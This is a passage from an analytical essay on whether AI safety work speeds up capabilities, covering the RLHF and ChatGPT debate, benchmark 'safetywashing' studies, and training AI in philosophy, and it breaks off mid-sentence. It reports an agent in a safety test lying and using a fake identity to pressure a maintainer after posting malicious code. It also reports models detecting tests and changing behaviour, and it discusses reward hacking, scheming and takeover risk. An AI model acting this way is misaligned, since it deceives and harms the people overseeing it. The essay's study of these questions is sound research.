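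Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he was probably happy to accept the figure. He also corrected his own objection, because variances add up to 100%, not effects, and a variance is the square of an effect. If a hundred independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by only $100 billion (since 100 × 10² = 100²). So a hundred things could each have made a $10 billion difference in a year when investment was $100 billion off its expected level. The objection is a good reason to be careful about assigning credit, but it doesn't refute Habryka's figure.

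Christiano and Habryka ended up disagreeing about how long AGI would have been delayed if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen, because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would be three to five times as effective at bringing AGI closer as ordinary AI investment, and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than that. He was even more worried that it had brought in large companies that were less careful than the existing labs and would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought that large companies might welcome regulation, since they can afford it more easily than smaller rivals can.

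### Whether someone else would have built it

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ouyang and colleagues provided some evidence on this when they compared RLHF with imitation for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the RLHF model's answers to those of a same-sized model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. That gap seems too large to say that imitation works nearly as well. But the preference could reflect many small improvements that few customers would pay for.

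Another reader suggested that the larger difference was in avoiding bad answers, which could decide whether a company dares to launch a product. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and became notorious for threatening users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that the next best method produced something nobody could sell. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not, so the problem may have been poor data instead. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because it is only one chatbot and outsiders had to guess how it was trained.

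They also disagreed about who would have done the work otherwise. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good in any case. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial success. Habryka wanted an example of an RLHF team with no link to Christiano's circle. The only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which was made up largely of former OpenAI employees.

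People who defend the work by saying RLHF would have been built anyway tend to overlook that this reduces the benefit they can credit to it as well as the harm. If somebody else would have built it a year later, Christiano brought both forward by a year, and he can't count the whole benefit against only a small part of the harm. He seems to have accepted this, since he said the value of building RLHF early was in starting on the next problem sooner.

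But in the same exchange, Christiano said the argument against his impact that he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models like GPT-3 and only began to work later. He had expected them to work on much smaller models and was off by about a factor of a hundred. Researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on things that worked at a smaller scale. This is probably the most damaging point anyone made in the dispute, because it reduces the benefit of the work, and it came from the person defending it.

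### Conjecture's case for a higher burden of proof

A month later, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which quoted Christiano's post and criticized the general form of his arguments.

One objection was that small early gains compound. AI progress looks exponential for now, so a slight improvement today could bring the first lethal system considerably closer. This objection is stronger against work that permanently speeds up progress than against work that gives a one-time gain. Suppose that capabilities double every year and a piece of work makes models 1% better once. Every later level of capability then arrives about five days sooner, whether the work happened one year before the dangerous level or ten, even though the gap in capabilities grows every year. If progress instead becomes 1% faster permanently, a danger that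 was ten years away arrives about five weeks sooner. Conjecture's argument is therefore stronger against ChatGPT, which brought new companies and money into the field, than against RLHF as a technique.

Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would quickly add up. If twenty researchers each bring AGI three days closer, together they bring it two months closer. Christiano's point about the size of the safety field limits how large the total can be. If safety researchers account for, say, 2% of progress, then even over ten years they can't have brought AGI forward by much more than ten weeks. But the objection does expose a flaw in the claim that others would have done the work. When the most likely replacement is another safety researcher with the same excuse, as Schulman may have been, each can truthfully say that abstaining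 would change nothing, even though it would change a lot if they all abstained.

Conjecture argued against the overhang defence on the grounds that removing an overhang is the same activity as discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. For a few years, few people knew about the technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it became public, labs trained their models to reason this way and capabilities jumped. Conjecture believed that progress had been drastically slower while the technique was obscure, and that nobody could know in advance which such discoveries were safe to release.

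Christiano could accept all of this, because his argument is about which weeks people lose. He believed that most useful safety work will happen once researchers have nearly dangerous systems, because only those will show realistic deception and reward hacking. If RLHF moved the schedule forward by a week, researchers would still have just as long with those systems. They would lose an early week, when few people were working on the risk. That is plausible for research that needs the models. But laws, treaties and the training of new researchers take time regardless of what the models can do. For that work, the lost week is a late one, when far more people could have used it.

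Conjecture's last argument was that the case for speeding up capabilities "should be overwhelming", not merely convincing. Capabilities work brings investment, prestige and published papers, so people look harder for reasons to do it than for reasons to hold back, and they will find more of them. One group can also go ahead without anyone else's agreement. If ten groups independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 65%.

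Conjecture thereby reverses the heuristic's presumption, putting the burden of proof on researchers instead of their critics. It gives good reasons to distrust researchers' estimates of how much their own work speeds up capabilities, including Christiano's estimate. The natural remedy is to correct the estimate, for example by multiplying the lost time by three or five, and then compare it with the benefit. "Overwhelming" doesn't specify how large the benefit must be, and a strict reading would forbid work that remains clearly worthwhile after such a correction. Others have proposed rules about which kinds of safety research to avoid, but these are similarly hard to apply to borderline cases.

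### Both sides' figures in the test

To make the estimates comparable, we can weigh benefit against lost time using the invented rate from the medical chatbot example, about 219,000 expected deaths per lost day. If we ignore the work's benefit to users, the last column shows how much it must lower the chance of extinction to break even.

| Whose estimate, and of what | Time lost | Expected deaths | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
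|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, his own work from 2017 to 2020 | about 3 days | 660,000 | 0.008 percentage points |
| Christiano, the release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 1.5 to 6.1 million | 0.02 to 0.08 points |
| Habryka, the investment ChatGPT attracted | 8 to 16 weeks | 12 to 25 million | 0.15 to 0.31 points |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so RLHF may account for as little as half of the last row. If Christiano is right that later jumps cancel most of any delay, all the figures fall further.

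RLHF could be justified even on Habryka's figures. Someone who thinks it is the first step towards a method that could control superhuman systems might easily believe that it lowered the risk by a third of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the approach is hopeless will put the safety gain near zero, and then even Christiano's estimate of three lost days is too many unless the benefit to users was worth 660,000 lives. Christiano acknowledged that if the approach were impractical, that would be a pretty powerful argument against RLHF, because most of its benefits wouldn't be real. He and Habryka mostly discussed the lost time, but whether RLHF was justified depends more on the safety gain, which neither of them tried to estimate.

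### What happened after 2023

Companies have since changed the method. AI models now do much of the rating that people once did, and some techniques learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers often train models using automatic checks of whether the answer is right. That so many variants exist makes it more likely that somebody would have found a workable substitute for RLHF, though most of the variants came after ChatGPT had shown how much money was at stake.

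None of these changes got rid of reward hacking. Christiano (2026) wrote in September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. It had long seemed that, in theory, this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that the danger is more than theoretical.

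He described one of them at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute had given a Claude agent a challenge in a safety test, and the agent posted malicious code to a real software project. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and used a fake identity to pressure them. The incident is a realistic case of an AI system misleading the people overseeing it, and Christiano had said in 2023 that RLHF would help researchers study such cases. It doesn't show that human ratings caused the behaviour, since developers also train agents on whether they complete tasks.

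Field reports that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for scoring well and doesn't teach it to care about helping. In a lecture that Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano also said that models can detect tests and already adjust their behaviour in response. That makes a good rating less informative about how a model will behave when nobody is rating it.

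Christiano's main warning was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. In September he had put the overall risk at 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three. By mid-November he put the risk for the next year at about 10%, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. He was also less hopeful about the methods that were supposed to follow RLHF. According to Patel's summary, better grading should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. This lowers any estimate of what RLHF's early start achieved for safety, although the field might be even further behind without it.

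Christiano now wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least several months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano worries that if a lab later slows down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view.

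In 2023 Christiano had argued that holding back progress creates an overhang, which makes later change more abrupt. Pausing work on algorithms while companies keep buying chips would also create one. The two positions are compatible if time close to the danger is worth much more than time far from it, as he has long believed. On that reasoning, losing a few days in 2018 did little harm, while gaining a few months now may be worth an overhang. The overhang defence then gets weaker as dangerous systems get closer, and a researcher who uses it today to excuse faster training methods can no longer count on Christiano's support.

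## Safety benchmarks: telling safety progress from general progress

The heuristic "good things are good" only helps people who can tell which things are good. In AI research, people often give a project the benefit of the doubt if its researchers call it safety research. But if the project mainly makes models more capable, its safety gain is small or would have come anyway, so the heuristic doesn't justify it.

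In January 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that people think of capabilities researchers as bad and alignment researchers as good, but that the two kinds of work are "almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). In July 2024 a team mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested how far this is true of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

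### Twelve tests in one score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. Their title is their word for presenting capabilities progress as safety progress. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled each test so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1.
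2. They combined the twelve results into one capabilities score, using principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones about 0%, and exactly opposite ones −100%.

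The formula in the second step is

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is a model's rescaled result on one test and each w is that test's weight. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85. One number works fairly well here because models that are good at one test tend to be good at the others. It captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

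To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the capabilities tests with each other and found an average correlation of 67.5%. A safety benchmark that correlates at 70% with the capabilities score is therefore about as good a test of capabilities as a typical capabilities test. They called correlations below 40% low.

| Topic | Higher correlation with capabilities | Low or negative correlation |
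|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, Sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ (clear questions) 76.8%, Winogender 75.6% | BBQ (ambiguous questions) −37.3%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, Discrim-Eval 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% | |
| Overseeing stronger models | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% | |
| Calibration (against accuracy) | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% |
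| Resisting attacks | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | Jailbreaks: human-written −31.4%, TAP −42.8%, GCG −28.4% |
| Weapons knowledge | | WMDP: biology −87.5%, chemistry −81.1%, cyber −86.0% |

"Safetywashing" reports that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely measured capabilities. Its results were similar when it replaced the capabilities score with the amount of computing used to train each model.

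The results often differed within a topic. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, but worse on Sycophancy, which tests whether a model repeats the user's opinion. A model's WMDP score falls as it answers more questions about weapons correctly, so a negative correlation with capability is almost inevitable. Still, these results contradict the idea that general progress makes models safer in every respect.

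Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better. The second model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. The other measure in the table leaves out the second part, and its correlation with accuracy is low.

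### How capabilities work gets the label

Ren and colleagues think the safety label often depends on who did the work. Papers from safety teams or famous safety researchers get the label by default, even when the same paper by other authors would look like ordinary capabilities research. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers can win grants by describing their work as safety research.

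Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't prevent general progress from being presented as safety progress. BBQ tests for social bias with ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. It also has a version with clear answers for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on that version as a safety metric. The people who label work as safety often benefit from doing so, so the label is poor evidence that the work is good.

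### What a high correlation does and doesn't show

A high correlation means that the more capable models tested usually did better on the safety benchmark. If that continues, companies will improve the result anyway by building stronger models, and research on the problem will add little. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to look for problems that will persist or get worse as models become more capable.

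But a problem that scale solves may still be a real safety problem. Even if larger models invent fewer medical facts, patients get bad advice until those models arrive. Paul Christiano made a similar point in the discussion of Altman's interview, when he agreed that a smarter AI is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misunderstanding a situation. The correlation is also based only on rankings, so it can be 90% even if the best model is still far too unreliable to use.

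Some safety problems will improve with scale, but not enough. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a chart comparing image models' accuracy with their ability to detect unusual inputs. The two rose together, but if the trend continued, a model with perfect accuracy would still score only about 88% at detecting unusual inputs, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. To do better, researchers would need a method that improves detection beyond what the trend predicts.

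A method like that is a safety gain however strongly the benchmark correlates with capabilities, and researchers can detect the gain by testing the method on a fixed model. Ren and colleagues considered making such tests the norm but doubted the norm would last, because people are under pressure to raise scores on popular benchmarks by any means. This is an argument that people will respond badly to something useful, but unlike with many such arguments, examples support it, including the misuse of BBQ and an earlier line of robustness research that dropped its controls for capabilities.

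Their verdict on oversight is less convincing. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, which researchers can use to test whether a person can get the truth from an AI that knows more than they do. A model's own score on those questions measures its capabilities, not whether an oversight method works. Testing the method requires comparing how well the person does with it and without it.

### Newer studies

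The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later work supports much of what it found. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Some benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capabilities benchmarks than to each other. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

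Refusal was the clearest exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency was just a measure of capabilities. A developer who reports only how often a model refuses harmful requests can therefore make an overcautious model look safe.

Desai and colleagues are more pessimistic than Ren and colleagues about bias tests. They found that BBQ accuracy is more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

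They also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. Whether an AI model graded the answers was a better predictor of how similar two benchmarks' rankings were than a shared label. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts, and a model may do well on one and poorly on another. If so, a company can't use one good score to show that its model is less biased in general.

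*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if the actions in a record are unsafe. Models' main scores on R-Judge had a 76% correlation with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the share of harmless records they correctly recognised had only a 16% correlation with MMLU.

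The main score has another flaw. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models scored, even though those five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 85% for recognising harmless records in their first nine models, but it fell to 16% with twenty. This is a reason to be cautious about the weaker correlations in the 2024 study, which used 26 models. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 33% in a sample that size is compatible with a true correlation from about −7% to 64%. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models came from the same few developers. The correlations around 80% are much more reliable.

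Another of Wang and colleagues' tests counts against Altman's claim. More capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a more capable model may be less safe even if it behaves no worse, because its mistakes can do more damage. For example, GPT-5 might help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 couldn't do.

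### The rule of minimal externalities

Hendrycks and Woodside proposed in 2022 that safety researchers choose work with minimal side effects on general capabilities ("capabilities externalities"). They also wanted researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety. These recommendations were part of an approach they called pragmatic AI safety. They used "general capabilities" to mean broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning and following clear instructions, not specialised uses such as climate modelling.

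They thought many kinds of research would pass, including defences against attacks and methods for detecting unusual inputs. Training on human preferences did badly, because people prefer smarter models. They split truthfulness into accuracy, which they counted as a capability, and calibration and honesty, which they counted as safety. They also said capabilities gains might be worth accepting if safety research ever became impossible without them.

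The 2024 results cast doubt on part of this proposal. Hendrycks and Woodside had recommended research on machine ethics as unlikely to speed up capabilities, but ETHICS, a benchmark Hendrycks helped create, had a correlation of 82.2% with general capabilities. ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs he also helped create, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary image recognition. Ren and colleagues reported both results and concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks are separate from capabilities. But researchers have to choose a project before they can measure its results, so they will often have to rely on intuition to apply the rule.

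Christiano and Hendrycks argued about the rule after Altman's interview, but both wanted to raise AI systems above the trend line on Hendrycks's chart. Christiano cared about how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability. He rejected Altman's view because he thought making systems smarter sooner doesn't help, since the weak ones were never going to kill anyone.

But Christiano thought that avoiding all safety work with capabilities externalities would mean giving up realistic approaches for small delays. He also doubted that the recommended topics were free of externalities. Companies hesitate to launch AI products that are unreliable or confidently say false things, so research that fixes those problems makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks replied that he was talking about general capabilities, not commercial value. He granted that safer systems sell better and could bring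 danger closer, but thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities.

That reply fits poorly with Hendrycks's main example. He blamed OpenAI's alignment team for ChatGPT's early arrival, and most of the harm he had in mind came from the investment ChatGPT attracted. A researcher who checks only whether a method raises accuracy could miss its effect on investment, which seemed to worry Hendrycks most.

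### The estimate of under 1%

Christiano wanted the dispute to be about quantities. He guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up total progress by less than 1%. For comparison, he thought an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities might add 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and progress depends heavily on computing power.

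Over ten years, a 1% speed-up brings AI progress forward by about five weeks, which means about 8 million expected deaths at the invented rate used earlier. To make up for this, the whole safety field would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which seems little to expect from a tenth of all AI researchers.

The estimate is based on the typical researcher, and a few unusual projects could matter far more. Oliver Habryka guessed that the investment ChatGPT attracted sped up AI by eight to sixteen weeks, more than this estimate attributes to the whole field over ten years. Christiano also excluded deliberate acceleration from his estimate. He thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by choosing to build large models such as GPT-3, not as a by-product of safety research.

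A commenter under Conjecture's post set out a fuller version with three quantities:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1% to 10%.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities, compared with what they would do if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.
- C is the number of months of safety research needed to make up for bringing capabilities forward by one month. The commenter guessed 10.

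In a month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress and bring capabilities forward by A × B months. The harm, as a share of the value of their work, is therefore

A × B × C = 1% to 10%

The commenter compared this with a rule that stops researchers from working on 30% of safety topics. Such a rule would reduce the field's output by at least 30%, and probably by much more, since the remaining topics would become crowded. Even if the rule removed all of the harm, the lost output would outweigh that benefit.

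But the conclusion depends on B, which nobody in the exchange had measured. If A is 10%, the rule could start to be worthwhile once B reaches 30%, because the harm would then equal 30% of the value of safety work. The commenter thought many people in the safety community would put B closer to 100%. At that level, the harm would be as large as the entire benefit, and the rule would be well worth losing 30% of the topics.

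### Whether a strict rule is safer than judging each case

Hendrycks accepted that the goal is to improve safety relative to capabilities, but he didn't think researchers should weigh the two case by case. Like Conjecture, he expected motivated reasoning to distort researchers' estimates. He also thought a measurable standard would work better as the field grew.

Christiano answered that a project that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities is better than a project that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities, if a unit of each takes similar work. If a unit of capabilities does as much harm as X units of safety do good, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. If a researcher believes that X is 2 and it is actually 8, the first project is still better.

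As with Conjecture's burden of proof, motivated reasoning is a better reason for demanding a large margin like this one than for a ban, because the same motives affect how people apply a ban. Someone has to decide whether a new method counts as honesty or accuracy, and a researcher who wants to publish it will prefer "honesty". Measuring the method's effect on capabilities helps settle such questions, so that part of the proposal seems worth adopting even for people who reject the ban.

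The commenter under Conjecture's post suspected that many complaints about externalities are really about the research not making AI safer. Such research would be a bad use of time even if it had no effect on capabilities. A good score on a benchmark such as TruthfulQA doesn't show that the research improves safety unless someone has compared the model with others of similar capability.

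## Training AI to reason better about philosophy and strategy

Dan Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to choose projects that don't advance general capabilities. In 2026 some safety researchers were doing nearly the opposite, deliberately trying to make AI systems better at philosophy, strategy and other subjects where nobody can check the answer. They expected AI systems to do most alignment research before long, and worried that these systems would be excellent at programming but have poor judgement.

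Training AI to reason better about philosophy and strategy deliberately improves a capability, whereas RLHF sped up capabilities progress as a side effect. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can get wiser about AI risk without also getting much better at building the next model.

### What the AI systems would need to be good at

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses automatic checks to train models in mathematics and programming. Models tend to be worse at problems without such checks, and alignment research has many of those. For example, no experiment can show that a plan for aligning a superintelligence works until someone builds the superintelligence, and by then it may be too late to change the plan. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith accepts that success at alignment may require a lot of research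 that is hard to evaluate with experiments or formal methods.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, gives the fullest account of the abilities needed. They use "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with dangers from other AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. They think this may be the best option left to a company in a great hurry, but they say it poses huge risks and would much prefer more time.

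For this, Greenblatt and Stastny want systems that are not only skilled at AI research but can also handle messy conceptual questions, anticipate safety problems, and make good decisions when feedback is poor or absent. If the first systems are good enough, they will make their successors better aligned and wiser, and those will do the same for the next generation. Greenblatt and Stastny feel fairly confident that something like this can happen, but they don't know how hard it is to build first systems that are good enough. They put the chance of success at over 90% given a good start and about a month's lead over other dangers.

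They would hand over to the weakest systems that can do the job, because they expect weaker systems to be less likely to scheme against their users. That is the main argument for improving conceptual reasoning separately, since a company that can get the judgement it needs from a weaker model doesn't have to build a more powerful one first.

A LessWrong writer who summarised Greenblatt's arguments estimated how fast this work would need to go. Suppose a rival is three months from building something uncontrollable, and dealing with that would take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress. The work would then have to go 100 to 500 times faster than people could do it. AI systems might think 50 times faster than people, and running a hundred times as many of them as there are human researchers might speed up the work by another factor of 10 to 20, for a total of 500 to 1,000. That would be fast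 enough, but the reasoning also has to be about as good as a human expert's, because a fast researcher with bad judgement reaches wrong conclusions sooner.

The same writer listed ways the argument could fail. If the company hands over on a fixed date, whatever its models can do by then, better reasoning doesn't lead it to use a weaker model. If it never hands over, people checking the work remain the bottleneck and better reasoning helps little. In both cases, some of the improvement may still help a hostile model scheme.

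### Dai's proposal and differential development

Wei Dai had long wanted AI systems to be better at philosophy, one of the neglected problems on his list. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), he suggested that strategy might be an easier target. A strategically competent AI might conclude that letting AI systems improve themselves is too dangerous, because they aren't yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. It could then help people arrange a pause.

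Strategy, like philosophy, gets little feedback from reality, and humans have to judge the results. But Dai thinks strategy has a clearer aim than philosophy and extends lower-level kinds of strategy that are easier to train. He would rather have AI systems persuade than refuse. A system that refused to do capabilities research would be disobeying its developers, who could probably train the refusal away.

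He also warned that the plan works only if the near-human systems are aligned, since unaligned ones could use better strategy to take over more easily. One reader doubted that strategic insight is what's missing, because plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the world to stop. The reader expected that AI systems which managed to refuse would mostly have done so by taking over.

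These proposals are examples of differential development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002 for technology in general. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, applies the idea to the individual abilities of AI systems in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*.

Many proposals for an international AI project would give it a monopoly on all the most advanced AI development. Forethought suggests a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still develop other kinds of AI. Governments would use grants, prizes and promises to buy to pay for the most helpful kinds, including AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation and finding agreements that benefit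 both sides.

Getting such tools slightly earlier could matter a lot if it changes the order of events. A forecasting system that arrives a month before AI research is automated can give governments warning, but it may be of little use if it arrives a month after. However, Forethought admits that outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with some extra training. If a model that gives good policy advice needs only a little more training to do good AI research, a rule that allows one and bans the other will be very hard to enforce.

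### Oesterheld's team and its benchmarks

Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has published on decision theory, leads the best-known attempt to do this in practice. His team at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, works partly with Anthropic. According to *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page on the site of the research training programme MATS, he wants to improve skills that are good for the future but that companies' usual training won't help much. That training might even make some of these skills worse, for instance by teaching models to flatter users.

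In November 2025 the team offered other researchers an early dataset, described in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* as "half-baked" but probably the best of its kind. A fuller version appeared the following August, when Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published three benchmarks:

- LMCA tests whether a model can tell good arguments from bad ones. It contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, with ratings by human experts.
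- ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think that A and B are more likely to be true together than A is alone.
- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about unusual decisions, such as how to act when someone can accurately predict your choice or when you are dealing with a copy of yourself.

The index combines them:

CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

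Human ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues expect that even an ideal model would score about 85 on LMCA. With 100 on each of the other two tests, its total would be 0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20 = 91. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

The LMCA benchmark avoids the problem that nobody knows the right answers in philosophy, because people can often agree that an argument is bad without agreeing on the conclusion. But Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so a high score mostly means that a model agrees with Cooper. Other experts rated some of the arguments, and they agreed with each other more than models agreed with them. This suggests that the ratings are consistent, but experts with similar views could share a mistake, and models would then score higher for making it too.

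### The case against

A critic on LessWrong raised four main objections to this whole family of proposals. The critic wasn't confident that the work does more harm than good, but thought it was a poor choice when other projects look as promising and carry less risk.

The critic's first argument is that much the same weaknesses hold back AI research and alignment research. Models have poor judgement about what to believe, handle messy conceptual problems badly, and are unreliable when no correct answer is available. Fixing these problems for alignment researchers probably fixes them for everyone. Another reader doubted that a model as good as a human philosopher would discover the next important AI architecture. The critic replied that inventing architectures and choosing research directions seem to depend mainly on this kind of thinking.

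The critic also expected gains to spread from one subject to another. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Conjecture had used as its example, looked harmless but improved many kinds of reasoning. Even if a method improved only philosophical reasoning at first, a company that saw it succeed could apply it to other skills. Others might be able to reproduce the method from even a vague description.

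The heuristic "good things are good" is a weaker justification here than usual, because if philosophy training makes a model better at AI research, that improvement doesn't depend on how people respond. Copying the method does depend on someone deciding to do it, but that decision is very predictable.

Shorter timelines also hurt some kinds of safety work more than others. The critic mentioned campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method, and building technology to verify how much computing power others are using. Better AI can make up for some of the lost time in technical research. But models from six months in the future wouldn't make it much easier to get a bill through Congress, while they would help AI companies a lot.

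The last objection is that the real obstacle to relying on AI is a lack of trust. Current models can be sycophantic and dishonest, and sometimes depart from the character their developers intended. Even if a future model could do excellent alignment research, the critic doubted that people should trust it to do so. On this view, skill will probably come with more capable models anyway, so safety researchers should work directly on trust, for example by stopping models from noticing when they are being tested.

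### Whether the skills come apart

Someone on Redwood's conceptual reasoning project wrote the most detailed reply in the comments. It was most likely Oesterheld, because the writer describes working on "our decision theory dataset" and Oesterheld announced such a dataset in December 2024.

The team member agreed that training AI on philosophy probably improves AI research somewhat, but saw no reason to think the effect is large. AI researchers at companies often told the team that a philosophy dataset was too far from the tasks their customers care about to help much. They said that training on one kind of task typically doesn't generalise very far, at least at smaller scales. Step-by-step reasoning and training models to follow instructions are exceptions.

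Some parts of philosophy also have little to do with predicting the world. A better theory of what people owe to future generations doesn't help anyone guess which training method will work. Strategy is harder to separate from prediction, because it consists largely of predictions about technology and other people. That makes Dai's newer proposal riskier than his older one in this respect, even if strategy is easier to teach.

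The team member also distinguished techniques from data. A new training technique is likely to work on many subjects, so the team has reason to avoid inventing one. But the team can record philosophers' conversations and train a model on them, because even a thousand hours of these recordings would do little to improve a company's coding models. It can also build tests or do the tedious work of adapting an existing method to philosophy.

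Philosophy may need different methods partly because of how RLVR finds new ideas. When a program can check the answers, a company can generate a billion attempts at a problem and reward the one brilliant success. Nobody could reliably find the brilliant essay among a billion philosophical ones, and a model trained on automatic grades might learn to fool the grader. So the team member expects companies that want AIs to be creative researchers to train them on AI research, where the companies can check results, rather than on philosophy.

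There is some disagreement about how RLVR affects open-ended thinking. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* suggests that RLVR may narrow the range of ideas a model produces and teach it not to admit uncertainty, since declining to answer earns no more than a wrong answer. If so, a model might be better at philosophy partway through training than at the end. That would be good evidence that skill at philosophy can be separated from the skills RLVR trains, but this is a hypothesis, and its author knew of nobody who had tested it.

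### The charge of inconsistency

The critic thought that supporters of this work were relying on three claims that are hard to hold together:
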